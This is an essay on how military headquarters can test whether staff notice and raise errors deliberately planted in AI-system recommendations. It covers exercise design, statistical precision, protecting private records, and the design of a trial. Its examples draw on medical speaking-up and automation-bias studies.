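It is unclear whether the 28 per cent refers to all cases or only to those in which staff noticed the problem. If it refers to all cases, staff raised about 42 per cent of the problems they noticed. The second reading fits the final result better, because 66 per cent × 28 per cent × 40 per cent is about 7 per cent, whereas 28 per cent × 40 per cent is about 11 per cent.

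When asked why they had kept quiet, 37 per cent had no answer. Another 35 per cent had seen the problem and decided not to bring it up, 12 per cent mentioned the doctor's authority, and 8 per cent said that senior doctors broke the rules every day anyway. A headquarters should therefore not expect an exercise to produce a clear list of reasons for silence.

The researchers revealed the purpose of the exercise before asking participants what they had noticed, so someone who had missed a mistake could claim to have seen it. Participants said they would have behaved the same way in everyday work, but they may not know how they would behave. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, another simulation study of speaking up, explicitly makes no claim about how closely people's actions in the simulator match their real practice. A military exercise may be more realistic in this respect, because the commander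 watching the staff also writes or influences their evaluations.

### Planting errors in AI recommendations

A headquarters can adapt the Erlangen test to an AI system in five steps:

1. Before the exercise, the people running it prepare about ten errors and spread them over several planning cycles, since a plan with ten errors in it would look suspicious.
2. The system's first recommendations are correct, so that staff have a reason to trust it.
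3. The staff plan and brief the commander as usual, with the dissent procedure in force, while an observer notes every objection.
4. After the commander decides, and before anyone reveals the errors, each person privately writes down anything they thought was wrong or had doubts about, and whom they told.
5. The assessor compares these private records with what the commander heard.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammogram experiment behind the second step. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 19.8 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7 per cent when it was right. Staff who have come to trust the system may therefore miss many of the planted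 errors.

In the fourth step, officers write down their doubts after the briefing but before they learn which errors were real. This timing is a compromise. Filling in the form before the briefing might prompt them to speak, but by the time the briefing is over, some will have forgotten a doubt or decided that it was unimportant.

Staff must be able to find each error with the information they have. Each error should also be serious enough to change the commander's decision and impossible to correct quietly in a draft. Some should be omissions, such as a minefield missing from the system's summary, because people who would question a wrong figure may still overlook something the system left out. The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues could not test omissions.

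The assessor should also count objections to sound parts of the recommendations, because a staff that suspects a test could otherwise score well by objecting to everything. If the exercise involves real vehicles, the organizers must correct the bridge rating before anyone drives onto the bridge.

An error counts as noticed if at least one person recorded or raised it. It counts as raised only if someone told the commander what would go wrong. The assessor should record hints separately, as in Erlangen, and do the same for concerns that reached only a colleague or the deputy.

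### What ten planted errors can show

Suppose staff privately notice eight of the ten errors and raise two of those eight with the commander. The detection rate is then 80 per cent, and the share raised is 25 per cent (2 of 8). The table compares this staff with two others.

| Staff | Noticed, of 10 | Raised | Detection | Share raised | What to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | The climate |
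| Second | 2 | 2 | 20% | 100% | Checking |
| Third | 8 | 7 | 80% | 88% | Neither urgently |

The commanders of the first two staffs hear about the same number of errors, but the staffs need different remedies. The second staff need better checking, because they already report everything they find. The first staff need a safer climate. If their private records show that they expected the commander to ignore their objections, the commander also has to start answering them.

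Ten errors give only a rough estimate of how often staff speak up. If they notice eight and raise two, the 95 per cent interval for the share raised runs from about 7 to 59 per cent, so staff could rarely speak up or could do so more often than not. Four exercises with the same result would make it 8 out of 32 and narrow the interval to roughly 13 to 42 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because the responses to all the errors in one headquarters depend on the same commander. Staff will also become more alert as the tests go on. A single exercise can therefore expose a staff that notices eight errors and raises none, but it cannot show that a reform has increased the share from 25 to 40 per cent.

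### Who runs the test and who sees the records

The person who runs the test should not work for the commander. Exercise controllers at a training centre or officers from another brigade could run it. The person who receives objections under the procedure should not run it, because the test also measures how well that person does that job.

The commander should agree in advance to a test at some point in the year, but should not know which recommendations contain errors. In Erlangen, the senior doctor knew everything and followed a script, so the test measured how staff responded to that script. In a headquarters, the assessor also wants to observe the commander's reactions.

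Private records need protection, because an officer who writes "I saw it and said nothing" has admitted a failure of duty. When Garber and colleagues studied residents who faced a supervisor's error, someone with no role in assessing the residents obtained their consent, and a research assistant they did not know interviewed them. A headquarters can copy both precautions. Officers should write under a code number, on paper that never enters the unit's network. The assessor should also find out beforehand whether they could be ordered to hand over the records, and tell the staff.

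The commander should receive only the totals. Even so, the staff will learn about all ten errors in the debriefing, and everyone will see that nobody mentioned the bridge. The commander may then ask why the logistics major didn't. The assessor can avoid this by choosing only errors that at least four people could have noticed, which would exclude the bridge if only the major and the engineer would have known about it.

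The division should not use one headquarters' result to rate its commander, because a commander who expected that would have good reason to warn the staff that a test was coming. The division could pool results from several headquarters to learn whether it has a general problem.

The people running the test should debrief staff the same day and reveal every planted error, so that nobody uses a false bridge rating in a real plan or keeps distrusting correct data. Nobody should ask an officer in front of the commander why they said nothing. St.Pierre and colleagues debriefed participants immediately but waited several days before asking for written consent to use the recordings, giving participants time to think. Officers could have the same interval to decide whether to allow any use of their records beyond the totals.

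Staff may resent the deception. A headquarters can reduce this resentment by announcing that some exercises will include planted errors. The announcement also gives the major an easy way to object, by asking whether the bridge rating is a planted error. Staff will therefore probably object more readily in these exercises than they would in an operation.

### Signs of failure between tests

A headquarters can run such a test only occasionally. Between tests, it can look for warning signs in the objections staff raise, though each sign may have an innocent explanation.

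| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objections | Staff are afraid or think objecting is futile | There were few plans, or they were sound | Outside reviewers look for errors in a sample of plans |
| Only trivial objections | Staff write something harmless to fill the form | Section chiefs settled the serious problems earlier | Ask the section chiefs what they changed before the briefing |
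| Objections only from people about to leave | Everyone else fears for their evaluations | People about to leave have the most experience | Compare with their share of the staff |
| Objections filed after the decision | Officers want protection from blame | A new fact arrived | Compare the time of the form with the time of the fact |

A lack of objections is stronger evidence that staff are holding back when they have reviewed more plans. The candid staff in the first example objected to 16 plans in 100. They would raise no objection to ten plans in a row about 17 per cent of the time, but to thirty in a row only about 0.5 per cent of the time. A commander who has seen thirty plans without an objection should therefore arrange a test.

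Even a few objections can show that staff who are about to leave object more often than others. Suppose six of a headquarters' 60 officers are due to leave, and they file four of the year's six objections. If all 60 officers were equally likely to object, the chance of those six filing four or more would be about 1 in 800.

Late objections are easy to miss because the file still makes it look as if staff are using the procedure. An officer who said nothing at the briefing might write an hour later that a bridge on the column's route could fail. The form would protect the officer from blame if the bridge failed, but it would help the column only if someone read it in time. The form should therefore record when the officer submitted it and when the commander made the decision.

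### A trial of whether safety has to come first

None of these checks can show whether a dissent procedure works only where staff already feel safe, but a trial could if it compared staffs with and without a procedure in both safe and unsafe climates. The procedure might require each section chief to name the weakest point of the recommended plan and the commander to answer in writing. The table gives invented figures for the share of noticed errors that staff would raise under each view.

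| Staffs | If safety has to come first | If a duty to object is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe climate, no procedure | 25% | 25% |
| Unsafe climate, procedure | 25% | 50% |
| Safe climate, no procedure | 50% | 50% |
| Safe climate, procedure | 75% | 75% |

The two views differ only about frightened staffs that have a procedure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial needs about 55 noticed errors in each group. Seven staffs with eight errors each would be enough if the errors were independent. But outcomes within one staff tend to be similar, because a commander who silences one officer will probably silence others. If the correlation within a staff is 0.2, the trial needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4 times as many errors, which is 132 errors, or about 17 staffs, per group.

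With two groups, the trial needs 34 staffs and can show whether the procedure helps in unsafe climates. With all four groups, it needs 68 and can test the procedure in each climate separately. Showing directly that the procedure helps more in safe climates than in unsafe ones would take about 31 staffs per group, or 124 in all. No army is likely to provide that many brigade headquarters, but a large staff college might form that many small planning cells from its students.

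The share of noticed errors that staff raise can also mislead, because the procedure may change what they notice. If a staff notices six errors and raises three without the procedure, but notices nine and raises four with it, the share raised falls from 50 to 44 per cent although the commander hears about more errors. The main result should therefore be the share of all planted errors that reaches the commander. If both groups notice 80 per cent of the planted errors, the test would need to detect a rise in this share from 20 to 40 per cent, which takes about 22 staffs per group with ten planted errors each.

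Researchers can assign a procedure at random, but it would be wrong to assign officers to a vindictive commander who controls their careers. A retired colonel could instead play the commander from a script. Researchers have used scripted senior doctors in the same way. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, the encouraging script included "Your opinion is important" and the discouraging one "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Of the encouraged students, 82 per cent questioned the surgeon's mistaken order and did not carry it out, compared with 30 per cent of the discouraged ones. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, likewise scripted a supervising anaesthetist to make wrong decisions while behaving either hierarchically or inclusively.

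The other solution is to measure the climate in real headquarters with a survey, then randomly assign the procedure to half of the headquarters in each climate. The fear would be real, but the frightened headquarters might differ in other ways, such as having less experienced staff. The scripted version is cheaper and should come first. If a procedure doesn't help even against an actor, it is unlikely to help against a commander who can end a career. If it does help against the actor, it might still fail with a real commander, so the trial in real headquarters would then be worth its cost.

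No completed study appears to have varied both the procedure and the climate. The table lists those that come closest.

| Study | Planted error | What the researchers varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| St.Pierre and colleagues | Seven mistakes by a senior doctor | Nothing | A comparison group |
| *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* | One wrong order by a surgeon | The surgeon's manner | A dissent procedure |
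| Friedman and colleagues | Wrong decisions by a supervisor | The supervisor's manner | A dissent procedure |
| *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* | Three staged events | Training in speaking up | Different climates |
| Kahn and colleagues | Wrong advice from an AI system or an analyst | The adviser and how well tested it was | A commander |

Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments on the related danger that standing procedures might tell military staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The planted-error exercise could also test this if some staffs worked under such an instruction.
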